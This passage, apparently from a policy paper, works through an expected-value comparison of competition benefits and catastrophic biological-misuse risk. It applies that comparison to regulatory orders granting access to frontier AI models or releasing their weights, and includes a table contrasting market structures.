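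The result changes if the worst case is a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. An order worth $2 billion would then break even at an added probability of only 0.02%, and even the order for equal API terms would have an expected harm greater than its benefit at the assumed 0.05%. An authority would have to show that such an order added practically no risk, which may be possible where attackers can already buy the same guarded service. This would be much harder for a withheld model, because the existing biology trials provide little evidence about the newest models.

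An authority may also reasonably refuse to issue an order whose expected benefit only equals its expected harm. The benefit goes mostly to the companies that get access and to their customers, while many of the people an attack would harm have no stake in the market. In expected value, a certain gain of $2 billion offsets a 2% chance of losing $100 billion, but a government responsible for public safety might not accept that trade.

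The formula can also test the sixth premise. Suppose an authority is considering whether to publish a withheld model's weights. Each point by which the model beats the best one rivals can buy adds $0.2 billion a year to the release's value, and each point by which it beats the best tool attackers can use adds 0.25 percentage points to the probability of a $100 billion harm.

| Market | Points ahead of the rivals' best substitute | Points ahead of the attackers' best tool | Benefit a year | Expected harm a year |
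| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several close developers, as in 2026 | 2 | 8 | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| One developer far ahead, as in 2023 | 13 | 13 | $2.6 billion | $3.25 billion |

The release's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit in both markets. With several close developers, the harm is five times the benefit, because rivals already have a good substitute and attackers don't. With one developer far ahead, the harm is larger in dollars but only 1.25 times the benefit. If each point were worth $0.3 billion instead of $0.2 billion, the benefit would exceed the harm in the second market but still fall far short of it in the first. On these assumptions, the case against opening the weights is strongest when the leading developers are close together and well ahead of open-weight models, which is also when the order would do little for competition.
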